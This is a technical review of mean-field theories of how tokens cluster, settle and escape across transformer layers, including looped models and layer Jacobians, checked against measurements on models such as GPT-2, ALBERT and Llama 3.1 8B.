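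Groups merge in pairs, starting with the closest, because the time a pair takes to merge is roughly proportional to $e^{\beta(1-c)}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two groups. At $\beta=20$, this factor is about 22,000 for $c=0.5$ and about 490 million for $c=0$. Plotted against a suitably rescaled time, the energy looks flat for long stretches and jumps at each merger.

The theorem starts from groups that already exist. In *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) study how groups form from tokens scattered evenly around the sphere. They use a close variant of the model in which the attention weights do not have to add up to 1. If the tokens were spread perfectly evenly, their pulls would cancel, but a finite number of random tokens is always slightly uneven. The model amplifies this unevenness, and the fastest-growing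 pattern dominates. On a circle, that pattern has 3 bumps at $\beta=5$ and 4 at $\beta=7$, and for large $\beta$ the number grows like $\sqrt{\beta}$. Simulations with 10,000 tokens produced 3 and 4 clusters, as predicted. Bruno et al. prove that the pattern grows, but they assume that it finally contracts into exactly that many clusters.

The time until the pattern becomes visible grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. When there are more tokens, they start out more evenly spread, so the unevenness has to grow more before the pattern is visible.

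Whether tokens form groups depends on the dimension. In the simulations with 32 random tokens, the tokens partially clustered in low dimensions, but in high dimensions they stayed apart for a long time and then collapsed together. The prediction for a trained model therefore depends on how many dimensions its tokens effectively occupy and how they are grouped initially.

### Three phases

*A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) fits these results into one sequence. It lets the number of tokens and $\beta$ grow together and allows query, key and value matrices other than the identity.

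In the alignment phase, whose length does not depend on $\beta$, the tokens move towards a small set of directions. When $\beta$ is very large and tokens cover the whole sphere, each token attends almost only to the spot that best matches its query. There is always a token near that spot, so the positions of the other tokens hardly matter. Each token therefore moves as if the layer multiplied it by the matrix $VK^\top Q$ and rescaled the result. Repeating this flattens the tokens onto the matrix's top eigenspace, the directions it stretches most. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are all the identity, this phase does not occur, because the matrix stretches all directions equally.

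Clustering takes a time proportional to $\beta$. The density of tokens within the remaining directions follows the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a solid. The equation runs backwards if tokens attract one another, so that small concentrations sharpen into clusters, and forwards if they repel one another, which smooths the concentrations out.

Merging takes a time exponential in $\beta$ and goes pair by pair, as above.

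Only the alignment phase has a proof under fairly general conditions. The clustering analysis assumes that alignment is already complete and that the matrices are multiples of the identity within the remaining directions. The merging analysis assumes perfectly tight clusters, and its limit holds only until shortly before the first merger. Bruno and colleagues leave open whether one phase leads into the next as described.

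The alignment phase may be the only one that a model of ordinary depth has time for. Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, put a bound on how far the tokens are from their projection onto the top eigenspace. If $VK^\top Q$ is symmetric, the distance is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\beta+1)}{\beta}}\;e^{Ct} + e^{-ct},$$

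where $C$ and $c$ depend on the matrices and the starting distribution. The second term falls as the tokens align. The first grows, because a finite $\beta$ lets tokens that are further away interfere. The bound is therefore useful up to times of order $\log\beta$, which Alcalde and colleagues consider the most relevant range for models of practical depth. In some of their simulations, the tokens later left these directions and gathered in the top eigenspace of $V$ alone.

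If a trained model had an alignment phase, a steering push outside the favoured directions would fade as the tokens aligned, while a push along them would survive. Researchers could find these directions from the weights without trying any intervention. But in a trained model the matrices change from layer to layer, so the next layer may shrink a direction that one layer favours.

### When tokens can see only earlier ones

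*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adapts the self-attention equation to the causal attention of language models, which hides later tokens, by ending the sum for token $k$ at $j=k$. The system as a whole then no longer performs gradient ascent on a single energy function, so the earlier proof fails. But each token now depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the tokens can be analysed one after another.

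With $V$ equal to the identity, the first token attends only to itself and never moves. The second attends only to itself and the first, so it drifts to the first one's position. The third attends to itself and these two, so it drifts there too, and so on. For almost any starting positions, every token converges to where the first one started, whatever $Q$, $K$ and $\beta$ are. This fits the observation from Pythia that first tokens hardly move in the middle layers, although a token with a very long vector would also turn little. In the long run, only a push to the first token changes where the others end up.

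Other tokens can also stay almost still for a long time. The pull between two tokens is strongest at an angle of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ and falls quickly beyond that, so a token that starts several times this distance from every earlier token is barely pulled. Karagodin and colleagues call such a token a strong Rényi centre, after a mathematical problem about cars parking at random along a street. On a circle, they prove that these centres stay nearly fixed for a time that grows exponentially with the square of their separation, and that centres early in the text stay longest. In one simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta=64$, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and were still in place at time 500.

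Karagodin and colleagues prove that other tokens gather around these centres if the centres are held fixed, but they don't bound how long this takes. The proof therefore doesn't show that the tokens gather before the centres drift away. They say the tokens take a time at least exponential in $\sqrt{\beta}$ to form a single cluster, and they consider the intermediate clusters more relevant to practice. If these clusters exist in real models, the best tokens to steer may be those that differ from all earlier tokens, since later tokens would gather around them.

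### Normalisation changes the speed

The self-attention equation corresponds to Post-LN, the original transformer design, which rescales the residual stream after every update. GPT and Llama models use Pre-LN, which rescales only the input to each component. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, show that both designs, and four others, lead to the same equation for the tokens' directions $\theta_i$, apart from a factor $s_i$ that sets the speed:

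$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{s_i}\,P_{\theta_i}\!\left(\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\theta_j\right).$$

For Post-LN $s_i$ is 1, and for Pre-LN it is the length of the token's vector. An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so Pre-LN tokens turn more slowly as their vectors lengthen. In the equal-angle case all lengths are equal, and near the end the length grows roughly in proportion to $t$. The gap $1-r$ then shrinks like $1/t^2$ under Pre-LN, compared with $e^{-2t}$ under Post-LN. Making the gap a hundred times smaller takes about 2.3 more units of time under Post-LN, while under Pre-LN the total time must grow tenfold.

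For 32 tokens with $\beta=1$ and a starting length of 1, the cosine similarity between tokens reaches 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 at about 2.1, 4.6 and 12.3 units of time with Pre-LN, and at 1.8, 2.9 and 4.1 with Post-LN. The gap is small at first and grows as the tokens collapse.

A third design, Peri-LN, also rescales the output of attention before adding it to the stream. In the same example, tokens initially converge more than five times as fast as under the other two designs, and their final approach is as slow as under Pre-LN. Karagodin and colleagues favour Peri-LN because it makes good use of both early and late layers. Despite the slowdown, tokens under Pre-LN and Peri-LN still end in one cluster whenever there are fewer than $e^\beta$ of them. For longer texts, the theorem does not rule out an exception in which the length of some token's vector stops growing steadily.

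### Matching model time to layers

The particle models predict that tokens first align with a few directions, then form groups, and finally merge. They also predict that each merger takes little time compared with the gaps between mergers. These predictions don't specify layer numbers, because a unit of time in the equation doesn't correspond to a fixed number of layers.

The most literal match counts each layer as one unit of time, as Karagodin and colleagues do when they compare the layer updates with the equations. With 32 tokens and $\beta=1$, the average cosine would then pass 0.99 soon after layer 4 of a 32-layer model. With $\beta=8$, it would be only about 0.03 at the last layer. The predicted collapse can therefore fall near the start of the stack or far beyond its end, depending on $\beta$, and real models have no single $\beta$ because every head in every layer has its own matrices.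 The simulations don't settle how many layers equal one unit, since some use steps of 0.1 and others steps of 0.01, which makes one unit equal to 10 or 100 layers.

Whole-unit steps are also too large for the equation to be accurate. If each layer adds the full weighted average and then rescales to length 1, three layers take 32 tokens at $\beta=1$ to a cosine of 0.60, whereas the equation gives 0.91. Geshkovski and colleagues point out that their results also have discrete-time versions, so the tokens still eventually collapse when steps are large, although the step size affects when this happens.

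With Pre-LN, layers cover unequal amounts of model time. Each layer advances Post-LN time by roughly one divided by the length of the stream. If the length starts at 1 and grows by 1 per layer, 32 layers amount to about $\ln 33 \approx 3.5$ units, and half of that passes before layer 5. The length grows this way at $\beta=8$, where a token attends almost only to itself. The 53.6 units needed for a cosine of 0.1 would then be out of reach for any real stack. Relative depth is therefore a poor stand-in for model time, even if it is a good way to compare trained models.

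A better match between layers and model time could start from the trained model. For each layer, one could take the actual token directions and calculate how fast the equation would turn them. Dividing how far attention turned them by this speed gives the model time for that layer, and adding these times gives the total for the stack. The comparison would also show where the theory fails, because if attention turned the tokens in directions unrelated to the predicted ones, no choice of times would make the equation fit. The feedforward network needs a separate check, because it also turns the tokens and the equation has no term for it.

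Another option is to fit the clock and $\beta$ to the average cosine in the first few layers and then predict it in the later layers. This is easier, but two adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth rise. The test would have to use layers or texts not used in the fitting, and the model would have to predict something more specific than a gradual rise, such as the layer where two groups merge.

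Some predictions can be tested without knowing how many layers make up one unit of time. In the equal-angle case, if the number of tokens is far above $e^\beta$, doubling the length of the text delays the collapse by about 0.35 units of time. If it is far below $e^\beta$, a longer text collapses sooner. Running the same model on texts of different lengths would show whether the layer of collapse moves, and in which direction.

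## Do trained models cluster, settle and collapse where the theory says?

Most of the clustering theorems assume that all layers share the same weights. Without this assumption, different layers might pull tokens towards different places, so the tokens might not gather. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, in which every layer has new random weights, as at the start of training.

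### Clustering with random weights

Their model keeps attention and normalisation but leaves out the feedforward network. Each attention head in each layer has its own random matrices. In the case they analyse most closely, the value matrices are zero on average, so the layers favour no direction, but the tokens still cluster.

The reason is easiest to see at $\beta=0$, where every token attends equally to all the others. Each token then receives the same average vector, multiplied by the same random matrix, so the layer adds one random vector $w$ to all of them. In many dimensions $w$ is nearly at right angles to every token. Two tokens of length 1 with cosine $c$ therefore end up with a cosine of about

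$$\frac{c+\|w\|^2}{1+\|w\|^2},$$

which is always closer to 1. The more the tokens already agree, the longer their average is and the longer $w$ is, so the process feeds itself. Let $u$ be the average cosine over all pairs, counting each token's cosine of 1 with itself. Koubbi and colleagues prove that for small $\beta$ and large dimension, $u$ closely follows the logistic equation

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u).$$

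An average cosine that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.5 after 2.2 units of time and 0.9 after 4.4. The place where the tokens gather is random and keeps moving, because each layer pushes the whole cluster somewhere new.

In this model, $L$ layers with updates of size $\eta$ and $H$ heads amount to about $\eta^2L/H$ units of time. The heads' outputs point in unrelated directions, so averaging more of them cancels more of the update. With $\eta=1$, 32 layers and 32 heads, the total is one unit, during which an average cosine of 0.1 would rise only to 0.23. A model that added its heads' outputs instead of averaging them would cluster much faster.

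Sharper attention slows clustering. When $\beta$ is large, each token attends to a single other token, and two tokens receive the same push only if they attend to the same one, which happens with probability of about $1/n$ for $n$ tokens. If all pairs start with the same cosine, the gap to 1 closes at a rate of about $1/n$. For 1,024 tokens, halving the gap takes around 700 units of time. In a limit with infinitely many tokens, Koubbi and colleagues find that cosines hardly change until a time proportional to the dimension. But their proof assumes that token density stays within fixed limits everywhere, which rules out tight clusters.

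Random feedforward networks can have the same effect, although tokens do not interact in them. In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) keep the attention weights fixed and draw new feedforward weights for each layer. Within a layer, all tokens pass through the same random function, which moves nearby tokens in similar ways. Agazzi and colleagues prove that this shared noise draws the tokens together on average if it is strong enough relative to attention, and they identify which activation functions (the nonlinear step in the feedforward network) meet the condition.

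Clustering is still not inevitable. Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, analyse tokens on a circle under linear attention, which weights tokens by their similarity rather than by its exponential. With one family of value matrices, the tokens oscillate indefinitely without clustering. With another, they cluster, but the clusters keep moving. Simulations in higher dimensions and with ordinary attention showed similar behaviour. So even in simplified models, the outcome depends on the weights, which in a real model come from training.

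### What training adds to the theory

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a transformer in which only the feedforward networks are trained. Attention uses the same symmetric matrix $A$ in every layer, for both the attention weights and the values. Each layer has its own feedforward network, and each token receives a little random noise. Training minimises a loss that depends only on the tokens' final positions, plus a penalty on the squared feedforward weights, summed over depth. Under plain gradient descent, this penalty is the same as weight decay, which is standard in transformer training.

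Attention first gathers the tokens into a cluster, which persists through most of the layers. Near the end, the feedforward network can push the tokens out of the cluster to reduce the loss.

The plateau in the middle comes from the penalty. Let $x$ be the tokens' distance from the cluster. Attention shrinks it at rate $r$, and the feedforward network adds a push $w$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -rx + w, \qquad \text{cost} = \int_0^T w^2\,dt.$$

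Suppose the loss is lowest if the tokens finish at distance $b$. Holding them there throughout takes a constant push of $rb$, which gives a total squared push of $r^2b^2T$ over the full depth. Letting them fall into the cluster and pushing them out at the end reduces the total to about $2rb^2$, because attention has little time to undo a late push. With $r=0.5$ and $T=32$, the total is $8b^2$ for holding and $b^2$ for the late push. Doubling the depth doubles the first total and leaves the second unchanged. With the late push that minimizes the total, the tokens are still only 5% of the way out six time units before the end.

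For the full model, Isobe and colleagues measure the distance from the cluster by an energy gap $\Delta(t)$, and prove that the best possible weights give

$$\Delta(t) \le C\left(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\right)$$

for constants $C$ and $a$ that do not depend on the depth $T$. Mathematicians call this a turnpike bound, after the way drivers on a long journey join the motorway early and leave it late. The bound allows an escape but does not guarantee one. A separate result shows that escape can happen. If the tokens start in the cluster and the feedforward weights start at zero, a single step of gradient descent makes the energy gap grow exponentially towards the last layer, unless moving the tokens a little would not change the loss.

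The theory's assumptions are restrictive. All eigenvalues of $A$ must be positive, with a single largest one, and the tokens must already lean towards a cluster when they enter the model. The possible reduction in loss must be small compared with the weight penalty, and attention must stay fixed during training. The plateau theorem describes the optimal weights, which gradient descent may not find.

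In their simulations, Isobe and colleagues moved 64 tokens on a circle for 80 units of time. The plateau was deeper and the final escape sharper when $A$ stretched one direction much more than the other. In further checks with 20 runs per setting, the full pattern appeared in every run at the reference setting. Extending the simulations from 40 to 120 units of time lengthened the plateau but not the phases at either end. Strong noise weakened the clustering and the plateau. Because the tokens in the main experiments started close together, those experiments hardly test the early clustering phase. When the tokens started spread around the circle, the pattern appeared only if they soon gathered on one side.

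In this theory, a steering push made during the plateau fades exponentially, so steering should work best near the end of the stack. Even a push applied to all tokens fades, because $A$ singles out one direction and attention pulls the whole cluster back towards it. With identity matrices, such a push would last.

Whether the escape takes up a fixed number of layers or a fixed fraction of them depends on how much model time a deeper model covers. The turns in the middle layers are smaller in deeper Pythia models, which suggests that deeper models cover a similar amount of time in finer steps. Relative depth would then be about the right way to compare models. If each layer were instead one unit of time, the escape would always take the same number of final layers, and comparing models by relative depth would be wrong.

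Isobe and colleagues made no measurements on pretrained models. They note that several known facts resemble their three phases, such as the fact that removing middle layers does little damage, but they do not claim to explain these facts.

### Token alignment in ALBERT and GPT-2

ALBERT is the closest real counterpart to the models in the fixed-weight theorems because its layers share weights, its tokens attend to the whole text, and it normalises the residual stream itself. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the cosines between ALBERT's tokens at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. The cosines concentrate increasingly near 1 with depth, as the theorems predict. ALBERT also has a feedforward network, which the theorems leave out, so the feedforward network does not prevent clustering in ALBERT.

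Farid measured GPT-2, which has 12 layers with separate weights, on 20 prompts. The measure rescales each token's vector to length 1, averages the vectors and takes the length of the average:

$$\rho = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\right\|.$$

$\rho$ is 1 if all tokens point the same way and about $1/\sqrt n$ if they are unrelated. Its square is the average cosine $u$ from the logistic equation. With random weights, $\rho$ rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, so the average cosine rose from 0.04 to 0.64. With trained weights, $\rho$ started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

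The random-weight result agrees qualitatively with the theory of Koubbi and colleagues. The trained result counts against a direct reading of the clustering theorems, in which the layers bring scattered tokens together. In trained GPT-2, the tokens are already aligned before the first layer acts, so their alignment comes from the learned embeddings (the vectors that the model starts from), and the layers add little to it. If the trained layers clustered tokens as fast as the random layers did, the logistic equation would take $\rho$ from 0.81 to about 0.99, but it doesn't rise that far. The architecture is the same, so the difference must come from training.

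This result is easier to reconcile with the plateau, since Isobe and colleagues assume that tokens start with some bias towards a cluster. But early clustering is missing, and we cannot tell whether there is a late escape, because Farid measured the residual stream as it entered each layer and so would have missed any change made by the last one.

The value of $\rho$ also has more than one explanation. If every token's vector contains the same large component, all cosines will be high even if the tokens differ completely in every other direction. A shared component that makes up 81% of each vector's squared length gives $\rho=0.81$ however widely the remaining parts are spread. A layer could rearrange those parts entirely without changing $\rho$. So a flat curve rules out strong clustering of the kind seen with random weights, but not weaker clustering in the directions that distinguish the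 tokens.

Alternatively, 81% of the tokens could coincide while the rest point in unrelated directions. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports something like this from token cosines at each layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model and of vision transformers. Many tokens became perfectly aligned while others did not. The token vectors then span fewer dimensions, but more than one. A histogram of the cosines at each layer, like the one for ALBERT, would distinguish this case from a shared component.

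Very large activations can distort $\rho$ too. Some models develop a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If many tokens have the same large coordinates, those coordinates dominate every cosine and push $\rho$ towards 1. If only the first token has them, $\rho$ hardly changes, because rescaling gives that token the same weight as any other.

### Why entropy dips in the middle layers

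Measured entropy looks more like the three phases than token alignment does. Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy, which roughly counts the directions that the tokens of one text occupy, falls in the middle layers of autoregressive transformers, in both language and vision models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar shape for the entropy of each layer in two newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy starts high, drops sharply and then climbs to a peak around layer 27 of 32. In Qwen3-4B, it also starts high and drops, then rises to a peak at layer 28 of 36. Both peaks come several layers before the last, whereas in the turnpike theory the tokens move furthest from the cluster at the end.

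The dip may have a different cause. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) connects it to the first token of the text, whose vector becomes extremely long in the middle layers of many models. The paper proves that activations this large must lower the entropy, and gives bounds on the reduction. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the dip appeared together with the long first-token vector and with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from the rest of the text.

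For example, if 100 tokens are at right angles to one another and all have length 1, the entropy-based count of directions is 100. If one token then grows to length 100, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the count drops to 1.1. The representation has collapsed by this measure, even though the other 99 tokens are unchanged and every pair still has a cosine of zero.

The particle models cannot describe this, because most of them keep every token at length 1 or track only its direction. A dip in entropy is therefore evidence of a clustered plateau only if it remains after correcting for length. Recomputing the entropy with every token rescaled to length 1, or with the first token left out, would show how much of the dip comes from that token alone.

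*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also proposes three phases: broad mixing between tokens in the early layers, compressed computation with little mixing in the middle, and selective refinement at the end. These phases line up with those of Isobe and colleagues but imply something different for steering. In the turnpike theory, attention holds the tokens in place during the plateau and undoes a push. If the middle layers instead mix tokens very little, attention has less opportunity to undo the push, and the residual stream may carry it forward. Measuring how long a push lasts in the middle layers could therefore distinguish the two accounts.

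The onset of compression may also help in choosing which layer to read. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found that in Evo, a model trained on DNA, activations surged at layer 11 and the representation came to span fewer dimensions. The paper argues for taking features from layer 10, the layer before, partly because representations there were spread over the most directions. This evidence comes from a single model, and the choice of layer 10 also rested on numerical stability and on earlier studies that favour middle layers.

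### Dimension across many texts

Measurements across texts give a different profile. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that dimension rises sharply in the intermediate layers and falls towards the output. They interpreted the peak as a phase in which the model combines abstract linguistic information. This may not contradict a plateau of low dimension, because Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts, whereas the clustering theories concern the tokens of one text. The two findings would both hold if the tokens within each text gathered at a place that differed from text to text.

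Entropy across texts changes with depth differently from dimension across texts. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of Llama 3.2 1B's states at fixed token positions across 262,144 sentences. The estimate was higher in deeper layers, with no dip in the middle.

Estimates of dimension also depend heavily on which words the texts end with. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using the state at the last word of each sample. Nouns appeared to occupy more dimensions in almost every layer when the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples about 43. The order reversed when each group had 25 words, with 400 samples per word.

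This happens because these estimates compare each point's distances to nearer and more distant neighbours, up to the $k$-th nearest. If the $k$ nearest neighbours are all other uses of the same word, the estimate describes how that word varies with context, but once they include other words, it describes how the vocabulary is arranged. With $N$ samples, the change begins at about $N/k$ different words, or 78 words for 10,000 samples and $k=128$. Osman and colleagues confirmed this formula at every scale they tested.

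This can change how the estimated dimension varies with depth. Near the changeover, the estimate is low in the early layers and reaches the high values by the last layer, although the model is the same. A peak or rise at some layer can therefore reflect the choice of texts as well as the model's computation, so dimension alone is a risky guide to where to intervene.

A simpler measurement in the same study is easier to interpret. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's closest neighbours were other uses of the same word. By the final layers, this share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, so late layers no longer group states mainly by the current word. That would fit a shift towards predicting the next word, but it is not an escape in Isobe and colleagues' sense, since it concerns different texts.

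### Models that repeat one block

Looped language models apply the same block of layers several times, so we can test directly whether their states settle. A state is at a fixed point if another pass through the block leaves it unchanged. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives a condition for reaching one. If each pass multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most $q<1$, then $T$ passes leave at most $q^T$ of the original distance. For $q=0.5$, eight passes leave less than 0.4%. The condition applies only near the fixed point, and a trained block is not guaranteed to meet it.

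In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 256 school maths problems. They ran each model for 128 passes, treated the final state as an approximate fixed point and measured how far earlier states were from it. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own fixed point, so the state went round the same cycle on every pass. The position of an intervention within the block may therefore matter even after the model has settled.

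The three models that settled all feed the original input back into the block on every pass, and Ouro does not. If a token's state is a single number, and each pass halves it and adds the token's input, tokens with inputs 1 and −1 settle at 2 and −2. If the input is not added on each pass, both shrink to 0. Feeding the input back therefore lets a model settle without its tokens merging, whereas in the clustering theorems settling and merging happen together. Blayney and colleagues found no consistent compression in the looped models, probably because normalising the residual stream suppresses very large activations.

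They also looked at the matrix that carries the state from one pass to the next. A linear system of this kind settles only if the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which each pass stretches or shrinks vectors, is below 1. It was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three converted models. To test its effect, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with the spectral radius set directly, using at most 16 passes during training. At 0.25, the models remained stable for up to 128 passes. At 1.0, the residual stream kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the number of passes used in training.

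Whether a repeated block settles to a fixed point depends on how the model is trained as well as on its design. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five passes and tested them in two ways. In the first test, they ran 64 passes, which should change little if the state has settled. In the second, they let later tokens attend only to the final states of earlier tokens, instead of the states from each matching pass. When training sent gradients back through all five passes, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by more than 25% in the first test and 21% in the second. When gradients went back through only the last two passes, it rose by at most 2% and 3%.

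Even when a model settles, its tokens settle after different numbers of passes. Huang and colleagues found this in Huginn, where they counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per pass from then on. A token's position in the text explained little of the difference in when it settled.

Designers also take steps to prevent collapse, so its absence from finished models does not show that models would never collapse without those steps. For example, *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses additional normalisation inside each block, which Huginn's developers had reported as a fix for states collapsing during training.

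These looped models allow a steering experiment that ordinary ones do not. In the one-number example, the effect of adding 1 to the state once shrinks to an eighth after three passes, but adding 1 to the input, which the model receives again on every pass, moves the final state by 2. If real looped models behave similarly, the effect of a vector added once to the state should fade, while the effect of one added to the input should last.

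### How the predictions compare

| Prediction | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with random weights bring tokens together | In untrained GPT-2, alignment rises from 0.19 to 0.80 | Supported in one small model |
| Layers that share weights bring tokens together | In ALBERT, cosines between tokens concentrate near 1 | Supported in one model |
| Trained layers with separate weights also bring tokens together | In trained GPT-2, alignment starts at 0.81 and stays between 0.76 and 0.87 | Not supported, although the measure could miss weak clustering |
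| Tokens stay clustered through the middle layers and can escape near the end | Entropy within a text dips in the middle and recovers before the last layers | Similar shape, but one very long token can cause the dip |
| Tokens within a text occupy few dimensions in the middle layers | Across texts, dimension peaks in the middle layers | Not a test, because it compares different texts |
| Repeating one block leads to a fixed point | Three of four looped models settle | Depends on design and training |
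| Tokens merge when they settle | Looped models that settle show no consistent compression | Not supported where the input returns on every pass |

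## How does a small change at one layer travel to the output?

The effect of a steering vector depends on what all the later layers do to it. If the push is small enough, derivatives give the answer. Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the state $x_\ell$. The next layer turns it into approximately $J_\ell\,\delta$, where

$$J_\ell = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial x_\ell}$$

is the layer's Jacobian. The identity matrix $I$ carries the push forward unchanged, and the second term is the layer's response to it. Every later layer multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, so the last state changes by approximately $P_\ell\,\delta$, with

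$$P_\ell = J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}J_\ell.$$

A gain curve plots how much a fixed small change at layer $\ell$ affects the output, for each $\ell$. Some researchers try to predict this curve with reduced linear models.

The full Jacobian covers all tokens at once, because attention lets a change to one token affect later ones. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 4,096 numbers per token, so for a 1,000-token text the matrix would have about 4.1 million rows and as many columns, which is far too large to store. Researchers therefore either study one token on its own or compute only the largest stretching factor.

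### Why eigenvalues can mislead

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks pushes in a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the most that it can lengthen any push. Eigenvalues describe something else, namely what happens in the long run if the same matrix acts again and again. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

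Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so repeated multiplication by $A$ eventually shrinks every push toward zero. But the singular values are 5.16 and 0.16. The push $(0,1)$ becomes $(5, 0.9)$ after one layer and $(5k\cdot 0.9^{k-1},\ 0.9^k)$ after $k$ layers. Its length peaks at 19.4 after nine or ten layers, is still 6.1 after 32, and falls below 1 only after 55. The push $(1,0)$ shrinks to 0.03 after 32 layers. Matrices like $A$, which lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, are called non-normal.

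When layers differ, we can predict even less from their separate eigenvalues. Suppose $A$ alternates with its transpose, which has the 5 below the diagonal instead of above it. Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.9, yet a push in one particular direction grows by a factor of 26.6 every two layers, without limit.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent avoids this problem by measuring growth over a stated number of layers $K$:

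$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma_{\max}\big(J_{\ell+K-1}\cdots J_\ell\big).$$

It is positive if some push grows. For $A$ it is 0.30 over 10 layers, 0.06 over 32 and −0.04 over 100, and it approaches $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$. Every push eventually shrinks to zero, so the zero state is an attractor of $A$, but a 32-layer network of this kind would make some pushes six times larger. So a claim that a transformer has an attractor means little unless it specifies over which layers and in which directions pushes shrink.

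### How many directions get through

The effective rank of a Jacobian product is the entropy-based count of directions from earlier, computed with the shares $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$. It tends to fall as layers accumulate, because differences in stretching multiply. Suppose each of 32 layers stretches the same direction by a factor of 1.2 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. One layer then has an effective rank of almost 4,096, but the stack has an effective rank of 1.5. A push along any of the other directions still arrives at full size, so a low effective rank only means that a few directions dominate.

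### Jacobians of three trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Llama's layers fell into three regimes:

| Llama layers | Largest singular value divided by smallest | Overlap of input and output directions |
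|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | About $10^6$ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | $10^2$–$10^3$ | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | $10^5$–$10^6$ | 0.56 |

The overlap compares the 64 directions a layer responds to most strongly with the 64 directions it writes that response in. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions. The ratio in the other column is smallest in the middle layers, mainly because they are further from erasing any direction.

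The overlap rises with depth because late layers increasingly pass the state on unchanged. Without the identity matrix, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every depth. A layer's own response also shrinks with depth, from 0.96 to 0.52 times the size of the full Jacobian. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that updates become smaller relative to the residual stream in the second half of the model.

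About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex numbers, which correspond to rotations. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. But a matrix of independent random numbers of this size would have about 99% complex eigenvalues, so this figure is weak evidence of anything the model learned.

The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. The steepest fall came from the early layers. For Gemma's 42 layers together, the effective rank was 5.9.

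### What training adds

OLMo's developers published its weights from before training, so Fernando and Guitchounts could check which properties come from the architecture alone. The effective rank of the full stack fell roughly eightfold with training, from about 326 to 42. The true drop may be larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values of each product and so could not return an effective rank above 512. The same limit applied to Llama, so the effective rank of its last layer may also be higher than 436. The figure of 6.7 is harder to explain by this limit because it is far below 512.

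They then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. Any Jacobian can be split into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, which in $A$ is the 5. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Removal also raised the rank about sixfold in the other two trained models, but made little difference in untrained OLMo. Replacing Llama's remainder with random numbers of the same total size gave a rank of 216, so the narrowing depends on the remainder's learned pattern as well as its size. Removing the remainder brought the rank to about a tenth of 436, which suggests that non-normality explains part of the narrowing but not most of it.

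Fernando and Guitchounts calculated these results from matrices and did not run the altered models. They also ran each layer on a single token, so attention could not draw on any others. The Jacobians are exact for that calculation but leave out any effect a push has through other tokens. The removal test used Jacobians averaged over all passages, which may blur directions that matter in only one text, though an average can still be useful, for instance as a lens for reading a model's states.

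### Stretching and alignment in Pythia

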